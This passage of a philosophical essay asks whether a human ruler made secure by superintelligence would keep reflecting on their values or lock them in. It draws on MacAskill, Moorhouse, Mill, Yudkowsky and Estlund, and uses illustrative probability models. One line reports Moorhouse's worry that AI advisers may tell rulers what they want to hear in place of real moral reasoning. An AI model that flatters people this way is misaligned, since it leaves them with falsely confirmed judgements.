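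Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because they have to deal with something going wrong in their lives, and discontented people tend to try entertainment and shopping before they try to improve themselves. A superintelligence could supply better distractions than anyone has ever had. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old with a superintelligence that grants every wish. The child would face difficulties only if they asked for them, and their mind would mature only if they asked for that too. They probably would not grow into the best version of themselves. An adult ruler would start with far more experience but have the same freedom to avoid anything difficult.

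This objection challenges Herd's central claim that safety helps people learn. Both views are plausible, because a frightened person is unlikely to examine their values calmly, and a person whom nobody can contradict has little reason to examine them at all. Psychologists have run experiments on how power affects judgement, but none has given participants as much security as Herd's ruler would have.

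Herd replied to the commenter that a good outcome did not depend on anyone changing their values, because an ordinary person who wished others even slightly more good than harm could just tell the superintelligence to make life better for people. This is easier to defend than the separate claim that a secure ruler becomes wiser, but it does not address the risk that a well-meaning ruler has a mistaken idea of a better life.

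The same commenter also noticed that Herd seems to assume the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for help to become wiser, and so would eventually ask. But the ruler might first make some other request that changed their mind in a stranger way, after which they would never ask for wisdom. MacAskill gives examples of such requests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty in their faith, and a political extremist might choose permanent devotion to their party to prove their loyalty. Some preferences would also be self-protecting, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and to keep wanting to. Herd says people dislike giving up the freedom to change their minds, but a zealot may see that freedom as a temptation and be glad to lose it.

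### How small risks add up

An illustrative calculation helps to show when the commenter's worry outweighs Herd's hope. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible that stops them from learning, such as fixing a belief in their own mind. The chance that they avoid this for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so they have about a 63% chance of doing it within the century.

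The ruler might instead share power irreversibly. Suppose the chance of that is 0.5% each year, half the chance of closing, and that whichever decision comes first is final. The ruler then eventually closes in two cases out of three. After a century, there is about a 52% chance that the ruler has closed, a 26% chance that they have shared power and a 22% chance that they have done neither.

A ruler who simply has plenty of time is more likely to lock in their own values than to share power. More time gives them more chances to do something they can't undo, as well as more chances to do the right thing.

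Herd would object that these chances should not stay the same. If secure rulers become calmer and wiser, each year should be safer than the last. Suppose the yearly chance of closing is 1% in the first decade, 0.5% in the second, and keeps halving every decade. Leaving aside the possibility of sharing, the yearly risks then add up to

10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 20%

and the chance that the ruler ever closes is about 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or 18%, however long they live.

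The chance of sharing power could also fall over time, as the ruler gets used to being in charge. The long-run results depend on which of the two chances falls:

| Yearly chances, starting at 1% for closing and 0.5% for sharing | Ruler closes | Ruler shares power | Ruler never does either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay the same | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Only the chance of closing halves each decade | 17% | 83% | 0% |
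| Only the chance of sharing halves each decade | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Both halve each decade | 17% | 9% | 74% |

Herd's argument requires the chance of closing to fall quickly and keep falling. If it halves every five years, the total risk is just under 10%. If it levels off, even at 1 in 100,000 a year, the ruler has a 63% chance of closing within 100,000 years, a short time for a regime that might last for millions. The hope that the ruler will eventually share power also depends on the chance of sharing not fading. Herd's point about freedom suggests that both chances might fade, since closing and sharing would each limit the ruler's later choices. In that case, the ruler most likely stays open-minded and in charge forever.

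The sceptics' argument requires the chance of closing to stay fairly steady or to start high. Some argue that it would start high, because a new ruler would soon have extraordinary ways to alter themselves and everyone else but would be no wiser than before. If a ruler had a 40% chance of closing in the first year, the overall risk would be large however safe the later years were. These sceptics also argue that a ruler could avoid ever being challenged by keeping company only with people who agree with them. A racist with hand-picked racist friends, for example, would never have to learn about anyone else. Optimists answer that after a thousand years such a group would surely have got bored of racism and become interested in other things. That may be true, but people who get bored could also change their friends, or erase their memories and start again.

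A well-designed AI could greatly lower the early risk by refusing to carry out an irreversible request until the ruler had understood its consequences and thought it over. This would mostly protect rulers from mistakes, and much less from choices they had thought through. A ruler who wants their deepest values to be beyond question could understand the consequences and still tell the AI to go ahead.

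The model doesn't distinguish between closed futures, but Herd thinks one locked into some set of traditional values, with everyone happy, would be fairly good. Someone who thinks most possible values would waste nearly all of what the future could offer will find an 18% chance of a closed future much more alarming than he does.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, the leaders of a world government can at first make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years, but no longer. They use those years to find ways of staying for another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, so they extend their control faster than it runs out.

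The leaders' chances of keeping power are better than one might expect. Suppose they have a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before. Ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years, and the leaders have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. If practice and better technology also halve their chance of failure each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The same effect helped Herd, since a risk that shrinks fast enough adds up to very little even over unlimited time.

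The range of things the leaders control can also grow. MacAskill suggests that a group might at first only make sure that it stays in power, and start fixing particular laws later. Or the whole world might agree to a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to much stricter ones. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make a constitution permanent. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have done so, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the Founders' liberal ideals.

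The early steps may look quite reasonable. If AI greatly speeds up technological progress, leaders will face new dangers such as cheap biological weapons, and widespread surveillance could reduce some of those dangers while also protecting the leaders. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds that temporary powers of this kind, such as the Roman Republic's emergency dictatorships and modern emergency laws, have tended to expand and become normal when any of the conditions that kept them in check weakened. People who gained power through AI would probably also use their AI advantage to entrench themselves further, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

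None of this shows that the leaders would stop learning. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on their values, so keeping power would not by itself settle the outcome. Escape velocity would also give a ruler the safety that Herd thinks would improve them. But leaders would make some of their most lasting decisions before they were safe, while they still had rivals, were afraid, and might not yet have an adviser they could trust. On Herd's own account, these conditions make rulers worse. Leaders who had only secured their own power could still reconsider once they felt safe. If they had also altered their own minds or built an army that obeyed only a fixed constitution, though, safety might come too late to make a difference.

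## The case that rulers would reflect only within limits they choose

Herd's ruler goes on thinking for centuries, but all of that reflection could stay within limits, so that the ruler never asks whether their values are right. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would have little interest in reflection that could overturn their values. They were responding to readers of their drafts who were hopeful about a global dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) that even some people who doubt there are objective moral facts share this hope.

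Moorhouse and MacAskill call the hoped-for result "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. It requires most people with power to arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. A dictatorship makes widespread convergence easy, because only one person has to hold the view. But that person still has to find the correct view and care about doing good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be best.

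### Why present agreement may not last

Some evidence supports this hope. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved over the past few centuries. But Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons not to extrapolate these trends into the far future, which apply especially well to a ruler whose power is secure.

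One argument is that people agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. You will want to be healthy whether you think a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what you want. With enough technology, however, the most pleasant life possible might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would be a poor life on the second view. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. In Forethought's mathematical version, each person's views follow a random walk, and the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. This assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth, which an optimist would dispute.

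People also adjust their morals under pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a secure ruler. Much past moral progress also came from mistreated people who protested, went on strike and argued their own case, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed to enjoy serving wouldn't want to do.

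### Turning down advice from a wiser self

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend their birthday present example. Suppose you strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight. Forethought's fuller text specifies that only your values would have changed, and that you would have learned nothing new about the gift or how much your partner would enjoy it. Would you now spend the money as your later self recommends?

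Many people wouldn't commit to doing whatever is good, regardless of what that turns out to be, and might think better of themselves for refusing. Philosophers have criticised this motivation, known as wanting to do good de dicto, as "fetishistic", and Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bernard Williams for the best-known discussion. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, people would reach one only by coincidence unless some of them were aiming at whatever is best.

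They suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on the good, expect their own views to survive it, or find their idealised self alien and unappealing. This is a guess, not a survey result, and the few people who might gain absolute power could be more or less open to reflection than most.

Hearing their wiser self's reasons might not do much to persuade a ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them now, unless they already want to defer to the person they would become. A ruler who lived long enough would have more time to reflect than the priest, but would still have to want to begin.

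Some rulers would care mainly about themselves. If two selfish people had AI advisers that agreed completely about what is good, neither person would act differently. Other rulers would set limits for unselfish reasons, perhaps because they took a religion, environmentalism or the priority of biological humans for granted. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must stay recognisably human in its values. On this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty however much moral reflection had gone into it. A ruler who believed this would have a principled reason to tell their advisers not to question it.

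Better advice would make such a ruler steadily more competent at carrying out their values, and they could easily mistake that success for evidence that the values were right. Whether they then entrench those values depends on what they refuse to question. A ruler who never doubts that people should govern themselves will probably share power, whereas open-ended reflection might lead that ruler to decide against it.

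### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong, or better or worse, whatever anyone thinks or wants. This seems to help the optimist, since a ruler who reflects well would have something to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true. But moral facts that don't depend on what people want may have little to do with what people want. The correct morality could therefore seem very strange to most people, and everyone might come to believe it without wanting to act on it.

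Whether they would want to depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate people. According to internalism, believing that something is wrong necessarily makes you at least somewhat averse to doing it. A ruler who came to believe that ruling alone was wrong would have some motivation to stop. But a ruler who expected this could avoid the question, as people who want to keep their money avoid lectures about their duty to give to charity. According to externalism, you can sincerely believe that something is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. The ruler might then learn that ruling alone is wrong and still do it, like someone who agrees that they ought to donate but never does.

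It is hard to say how often discovering the truth would fail to change a ruler in these ways. If internalism is true, a ruler can avoid only the conclusions they foresee, so one who reflected out of curiosity, or to get better at ruling, might arrive at a belief that changed what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill also allow that, on strong forms of realism, people might come to want what is best as they reflect, even if they did not want it at the start.

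### If there are no moral facts

Antirealists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. On the simplest subjectivist view, "better" means what you now prefer. A more sophisticated subjectivist says it means what you would prefer after some ideal process of reflection, so people who disagree now could still agree in the end.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead subjectivists to the same views. If one process of reflection were objectively correct, everyone might use it and reach the same conclusions. But someone who became a subjectivist because they doubted that there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of reflecting. If people choose their own methods, they can differ over how much weight to give first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far from their present preferences they are willing to go.

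They can also differ over a great many details of what is good, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters". For example, two classical utilitarians both want the greatest possible sum of happiness, but to agree on what to do with a galaxy, they would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought's notes cite Derek Parfit's observation that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. If Parfit is right, the utilitarians can't settle which experiences are best by looking more closely at pleasure.

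Some readers replied that after reflection they would expect to want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this as a reason to expect convergence. But they compare the readers' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that they and a classmate will be best friends forever, since both people will have changed enormously by the end.

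A ruler who is an antirealist, meaning they don't believe in an objective ethical truth, also has less reason to keep reflecting once it becomes unpleasant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why an antirealist shouldn't just stop at that point. A ruler could stop as soon as their conclusions began to threaten their power.

### Two rulers who make no mistakes

Philosophers often describe good moral reasoning as a search for "reflective equilibrium", which means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Computer models of this process give some idea of how often careful thinkers agree.

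Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated agents who each start with commitments to accept or reject some of seven sentences, which are linked by randomly generated arguments. Each agent looks for a simple theory that accounts for its commitments, revises the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats this until nothing improves. In 2,444 pairs, each agent reached a single, fully coherent end point. The two agents reached the same end point in only 648 of those pairs (27%).

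The agents moved closer together. Across a larger set of pairs, the share whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%, although part of the rise came from agents resolving contradictions in their own starting views. In a second set of simulations, a median of 870 starting points led to only 22 end points. Yet reflection settled no question for everyone, since for every sentence, some end points included it and others included its negation.

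Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement. They designed ten agents so that each was guaranteed to reach equilibrium. When the agents began with different rules, they ended up in nearly ten different equilibria. Agents that began with the same rule could still diverge, because when a case seems to refute a principle, it can be legitimate either to change the principle or to ignore the intuition.

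In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, most agents agreed only when they shared almost everything, including the order in which they considered cases. Agreement also became more likely, though still not certain, when all the agents had the same intuitions and these clustered around a key feature. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because their members talk to each other. The simulated agents never do, and a ruler who reflects alone is in much the same position. However, the models contain no moral truth to find, so they can show only that consistency is not enough to produce agreement.

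An invented example shows what this could mean for lock-in. Ruth and Omar rule different worlds. Both believe that a life is better the happier it is, but they also find it obvious that a person kept in constant bliss, with no friends and nothing to do, is not living well. Their AI advisers truthfully tell them that these two beliefs conflict, and that they could soon give all their subjects that life of constant bliss. Ruth keeps the principle and decides that her intuition is left over from a time when idle people starved. Omar keeps the intuition and now believes instead that a life is better the more a person achieves their goals.

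Suppose two rulers, Ruth and Omar, agree on all the facts, including how their subjects would feel and what they would want. Both consider a thousand more cases, but Ruth judges each by happiness and Omar by achievement, so their later judgements fit the choices they have already made. When some subjects say they don't want constant bliss, Ruth dismisses the objection as a leftover instinct, while Omar thinks it settles the matter. Their advisers check both sets of beliefs for contradictions and find none. Each ruler feels confirmed, can explain where the other went wrong, and locks in a future that the other would consider nearly worthless.

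If there is a moral truth, Ruth and Omar are in the same position as the ten certain rulers in the reply to Calvin, because the test they both passed can't show which of them is right. If there is no moral truth, neither has made a mistake, and whichever of them ruled everyone would permanently shut out values at least as well supported as their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scene from Douglas Hofstadter to explain why modern people see history as progress towards modern values. Friends stand along a beach at sunset, and each sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Ruth and Omar would probably each see their own reflection as progress towards the values they ended up with.

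### Facts, plain errors and abundance

Real disagreements are often easier to resolve than this one. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* notes that realists who expect convergence have to show that most disagreements that seem fundamental are not really so. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much of today's disagreement is factual, and they expect advanced AI to give people far more accurate beliefs. A ruler who persecuted a minority because of an imagined conspiracy might well stop after accepting evidence that the conspiracy did not exist.

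They also expect AI to eliminate most "transparent" errors, meaning mistakes in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. AI might do much more, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared even our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the job. Moorhouse and MacAskill say people could eventually run billions of simulations of their own reflection, with different starting points and methods, but doubt that even this would bring most people to the same view.

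Reflection might still make a ruler less sure of themselves. If Ruth ran her reflection again and had half the copies keep the intuition instead of the principle, many of them might end up agreeing with Omar. She would then learn that her conclusion depended on a choice she could reasonably have made differently. But she would have to ask for the experiment, and a ruler who treated the principle as beyond question never would. She would also need an honest adviser. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that AI systems may produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Moral reasoning is harder to train than skills with plenty of uncontroversial right answers, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like.

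The hope that abundance will make rulers generous doesn't require anyone to change their values. In the version that Moorhouse and MacAskill examine, people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, whereas there is nearly always someone else to help. Forethought's notes represent this as

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*

where *x* is what you spend on yourself, *y* is what you spend on others, and each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before. To take an illustrative case, let *f*(*x*) = 100 ln *x*. An extra unit spent on yourself is then worth 100/*x*, so you keep the first 100 units and give away the rest. Someone with 1,000 units gives away 90%, and someone with a million gives away 99.99%.

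Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that most resources will go to whichever preferences are hardest to satisfy, but they point out that those preferences might not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more years of bliss, more shrines to themselves, or galaxies to own as collector's items. If *f*(*x*) in the illustration is 100 ln *x* + 1.1*x*, an extra unit spent on yourself is always worth more than 1, so you give away nothing however rich you become. A selfish preference of this kind only has to be slightly stronger than the altruistic one for all the resources to go to it. The same could happen with an ideological preference, and a ruler who spent whole galaxies on a mistaken idea of what was good for people would consider it generous.

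The evidence from today's rich is mixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% real return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they would be giving away about 6% of that income. The figure is rough, partly because it assumes that billionaires give in the same proportion as people with $30 million. Forethought's notes add that donations may be 20–50% of what billionaires actually spend, since they reinvest most of their income. Measured against spending, billionaires look much more generous, but the reinvestment suggests that very rich people keep most of what they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruism in future, but that this is not a strong reason to expect most resources to go there or the altruists to have the right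 values.

A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested that richer and happier people have more time and energy to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that among the ultra-wealthy, thinking about ethics still competes with other uses of their leisure time.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider WAM-convergence unlikely. They put more hope in a future where only some people find the right view and then bargain with everyone else, but a single ruler doesn't need to bargain. The same reader pointed out that concentrating power makes the outcome more of a gamble, and MacAskill agreed. Suppose one person in ten would end up with the right values and act on them. If everyone has equal power, they control a tenth of it, and moral trade might turn that into, say, half of what matters. A ruler chosen at random has a 1 in 10 chance of securing all of what matters and otherwise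 secures none of it, so the expected value is 0.1 instead of 0.5. If trade achieved nothing, the two arrangements would be equally good on average. However, dictators aren't chosen at random, and the kind of people MacAskill expects to seize power would make the gamble worse.

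## The case that being right does not entitle anyone to rule alone

A ruler who is certain of their values won't worry about the odds that a randomly chosen dictator would be wrong. General arguments that people should hedge against moral uncertainty, since any moral view might be mistaken, won't have much effect on them either. A few arguments can still persuade such a ruler because they don't require the ruler to doubt their values, and one of these would apply even if those values were correct.

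### Mill on infallibility

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion is assuming that they can't be wrong. He objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of the answer. He said he would condemn this just as strongly if it served his own deepest convictions. His objection therefore applies even to a ruler who has good reasons for their views.

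Mill noticed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible, but few people doubt any particular belief they feel certain of. He thought absolute princes were especially prone to this, because they are used to deference and so trust their own opinions on almost every subject. Most other people trust whatever their church, party or class believes. It doesn't bother them that the causes that made someone an Anglican in London would have made the same person a Buddhist in Beijing.

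He also considered the obvious objection that suppressing a dangerous doctrine is no different from other acts of government. Governments raise taxes and fight wars based on judgements that may be wrong, and nobody thinks they should stop governing. On this view, a government that is sure a doctrine will do great harm, and lets it spread anyway, might be cowardly. A defender of permanent control can make the same argument, since refusing to act on your best judgement is also a choice.

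Mill answered that relying on a belief because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. He thought only the first was justified, because human judgement deserves trust only while people have some means of correcting it. His example was Newton's physics, which people could be so sure of only because anyone was free to question it. Physicists later found that Newton's laws are only approximately true, which strengthens the example, because even a belief people were that sure of needed correcting.

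Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion true because it has survived open challenge and assuming it true in order to prevent challenge. A ruler who introduces a tax is doing the first as long as people can complain about the tax and get it repealed, but not if the ruler builds machines to enforce it forever. An ordinary law only needs to withstand the objections raised so far, while a permanent one must withstand every objection anyone will ever raise, including those that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, and no debate beforehand can test it against those. Mill did think that someone who has sought out every criticism they can find may trust their own judgement over that of people who haven't. A ruler who had spent a century arguing with the best critics could claim this right, but on Mill's terms would lose it by shutting the critics out afterwards.

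Mill was writing about speech, though, and a ruler might leave speech alone. People could be free to criticise the constitution, and even to refute the ruler's values, while machines went on enforcing it regardless. This ruler would obey Mill's rule about discussion but defeat its purpose, which was to let people correct their mistakes. Mill's argument has less clear implications for a ruler like Herd's, who keeps all their power but listens to critics and leaves their values open. That ruler can still correct mistakes, although nobody else can. Mill's distinction therefore counts more heavily against fixing values than against keeping power.

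The ruler could reply that sharing power is also permanent and rests on a judgement that might be wrong. That is true, but people who have a say can keep arguing about what is good, and could even decide to put one person in charge again. The ruler may fear that one of them will lock in something worse first, but being certain of one's own values is not evidence that this will happen.

Mill gives the example of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill considered him the most enlightened man of his time and his private writings the finest ethical work of the ancient world, yet held him responsible for persecuting Christians. (Historians have questioned how much of the persecution he ordered himself.) In Mill's account, the emperor acted from a sense of duty, because he believed that reverence for the old gods held Roman society together and that the new religion would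 pull it apart. Mill asked anyone who wants to punish opinions to consider whether they are wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

This defence of persecution relied on the usefulness of the old religion as well as its truth. A modern ruler might similarly admit that their values could be wrong but insist that society needs fixed values to survive. Mill answered that people can dispute whether a belief is useful just as much as whether it is true. The ruler would still be claiming to be infallible, but about what is useful instead of what is true.

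Mill also rejected the idea that truth always defeats persecution. He said the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's one real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when nobody can suppress it. An AI-enforced constitution could remove even this advantage, because such a time might never come.

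Mill also argued that if nobody may challenge a belief, even a true one becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without knowing the reasons for it. He made an exception for geometry, where there is nothing to say on the other side. A ruler might think the same is true of their ethics, or might not mind if people forgot the reasons as long as machines kept enforcing the rules. The argument will therefore persuade only a ruler who wants people to understand the values they live by.

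### Distrusting your own case for power

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superintelligence, gives a reason to distrust the belief that one would use power well. He observes that revolutionaries tend to start out believing they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and end up corrupt themselves. He suggests that humans evolved to behave this way, because ancestors who sincerely believed they were taking power for the good of the tribe, and then used it to benefit themselves without having planned to, left more descendants.

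If your mind works like this, your sense that taking power is right is weak evidence that it is. Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware" and proposes the rule that, for the good of the tribe, you should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The odd wording is deliberate, because if the rule covered only cases where taking power *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is.

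Philosophers call information of this kind higher-order evidence. It bears on how well you are reasoning, or on the situation you are reasoning in, rather than directly on the subject you are reasoning about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who is flying a small plane and correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time. The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, but it would seem reckless for her to fly on.

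An invented example shows how much the same kind of evidence could matter to a ruler. Suppose 2,000 people could each take permanent control, and that this would be best in 200 of those cases. These 200 people are split evenly between two groups of 1,000. People in the first group reason soundly and get the right answer 95% of the time. People in the second group are biased. Those in that group who should take control recognise it 95% of the time, but those who shouldn't wrongly conclude that they should 80% of the time.

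| | Rightly conclude "I should rule" | Wrongly conclude "I should rule" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sound reasoners | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| 1,000 biased reasoners | 95 | 720 | 815 |

Each person starts with a 50% chance of being biased, but 85% of the 955 who conclude that they should rule are biased. Reaching that conclusion raises the chance that a person should rule only from 10% to 20%. Anyone who feels certain at that point is badly overconfident, and the biased people feel just as certain as the unbiased ones.

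A ruler will want to say that their excellent arguments prove they are one of the sound reasoners. Aisha could similarly argue that she must be immune to hypoxia, because she concluded that she has enough fuel and her gauges show that she does. Many philosophers think this is cheating. Their view, called Independence, is that you have to set aside the reasoning in question when you judge whether it is reliable.

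Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and several other philosophers disagree. They argue that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, because her evidence still supports it, while doubting that she reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a strange consequence of this view, which Sophie Horowitz pointed out. If Aisha were in this situation many times, she could check her conclusions against themselves, find that she had been right every time, and decide that she had never been impaired. A ruler who judged their decisions by their own values would also find that they had always been right.

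Independence has a real drawback, because someone who has reasoned perfectly will end up less accurate by taking the warning seriously, as Aisha would, since she does have enough fuel. A ruler can also use the principle to cast doubt on itself, since philosophers disagree about it and disagreement among competent people is higher-order evidence. David Christensen replies that a principle can be correct and binding even for someone who has good reason to doubt it. None of this settles the dispute, but a ruler would have to be very confident to stake the whole future on Lasonen-Aarnio being right.

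#### A ruler who already has power

Yudkowsky's rule is about seizing power, but a secure ruler already has it and may not have cheated to get it. The evolutionary explanation probably still applies, since an ancestor who benefited from gaining power would usually have benefited from keeping it too. But while someone without power can follow the rule by doing nothing, doing nothing leaves a ruler in charge, so the rule no longer gives clear advice.

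A modified rule could help by forbidding rulers to make their power harder to remove in the name of everyone's good, even when doing so would benefit everyone. A ruler who followed it would not have to resign immediately, but could not build a loyal army or a permanent constitution. They would be least able to trust their own judgment on steps that can't be undone. The rule would not stop them from ruling for a very long time, and it hardly applies to a ruler who locks in their values and then retires, because that ruler no longer gains personally.

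The direction of the bias also matters. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate how much they harm others when they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. Similarly, an unusually guilt-ridden ruler could be too eager to hand over power. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account is also a conjecture for which the essay offers little evidence. A ruler who wanted to know how far to distrust themselves would have to look at how other people have behaved once they held power.

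#### Would self-distrust block justified action?

Philosophers ask whether you would push one innocent person in front of a train to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human could be as certain of the facts as the example requires, then admits that this is a dodge. People do face such choices. Any legal system that jails the guilty will also jail some innocent people, even if nobody writes down how many are acceptable.

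He thinks people produce better results when they follow his rule than when they decide case by case, but he doesn't think the rule is a basic moral truth. He would exempt a society of well-calibrated AI systems, though whether real AI systems need similar rules is a separate question. Because the argument is about results, it could persuade a ruler who cares about nothing else.

Such a ruler might still ask whether the rule prevents more good than harm. In the example above, it would stop 190 people who should have taken control and 765 who shouldn't. If each of the 765 would do the same amount of harm, the rule is worth following unless each of the 190 would do more than four times that much good. But to estimate that ratio, a ruler has to rely on the same judgment that, under the rule, they shouldn't trust.

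Emergencies are the hardest cases. Someone might be able to stop a massacre only by taking control of the country, and it would be terrible if they held back because they distrusted themselves. But stopping a massacre requires only temporary power. A ruler needs a different argument for keeping control after the killing has stopped. The usual one is that somebody worse might take over, but that risk never goes away, so it could be used to justify ruling forever.

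A ruler could check their reasoning by asking people who would gain nothing from the ruler's control whether they agree with it. These people are in a similar position to a mechanic on the ground who looks at the same readings as Aisha. Hypoxia gives Aisha a reason to doubt her calculation, but the mechanic has no such reason. Their agreement would support the ruler's reasoning, because the ruler's own appetite for power could not have produced it. However, people who live under a secure ruler may not feel free to disagree.

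### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that even if a ruler passed every such test and had the correct values, this would not give them a right to rule. He distinguishes two things that even a very powerful government can lack: authority, which is the moral power to oblige people by giving them orders, and legitimacy, which is moral permission to issue and enforce those orders because of the process that produced them.

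Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. He denies that the people who know more should therefore be in charge, and calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what treatment you need, but their right to operate comes mostly from your consent.

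Estlund's best example supposes that Catholicism is true and that whoever knows the truth may force others to live by it. To find out whether Catholics may rule, we would then only have to decide whether they were right. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan, Estlund adds that if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide, and the rest of us "would be spared the trouble". He thinks this can't be the right account of who may rule. A secure ruler who has reflected alone is in much the same position as those powerful Catholics.

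Unlike Bayle's objection, Estlund's would hold even if only the true sect ever used force. He proposes that nobody may rule without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, but crazy or vicious views, such as the view that one race should rule the others, don't qualify. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule would therefore count even if the Pope had direct knowledge of God's will. Likewise, a thoughtful subject who wrongly rejects the ruler's values would still have a complaint against being made to live by them.

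Estlund compares democracy to trial by jury. If a properly run jury wrongly acquits someone, other people still have a duty not to punish that person themselves. The verdict binds them even when the jury is wrong, but it does so partly because juries tend to get things right. For the same reason, Estlund rejects deciding elections by coin toss, which would be fair but no better than chance. Democracy only has to do better than chance and better than any other arrangement acceptable to all qualified views.

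#### Brennan's reply

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by people with knowledge, in a way that avoids the fallacy. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he agrees that experts have no right to be bosses, but argues that incompetent and unreasonable people have no such right either, and that voters are bosses of a sort. It would be wrong to enforce the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence or convicted a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks the same is true of an electorate that chooses a government in this way. He would give the vote only to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

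Brennan's argument would not justify a ruler advised by a superintelligence in excluding everyone else from power, even if everyone else looked incompetent by comparison. Excluding them would not show that the ruler is entitled to power, and Brennan leaves open whether anyone should hold power at all. Nor could the ruler exclude people merely for disagreeing, because Brennan says that being morally reasonable doesn't require having correct moral beliefs. Anyone willing to study could take Brennan's competence test, so almost nobody would be shut out permanently. He would also try the scheme in a single American state first, in case it went badly.

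Brennan also applies his standard to each decision separately. A jury's good record on other cases doesn't excuse one it decided carelessly. A ruler who fixes the law for situations nobody has imagined yet can hardly have considered them competently.

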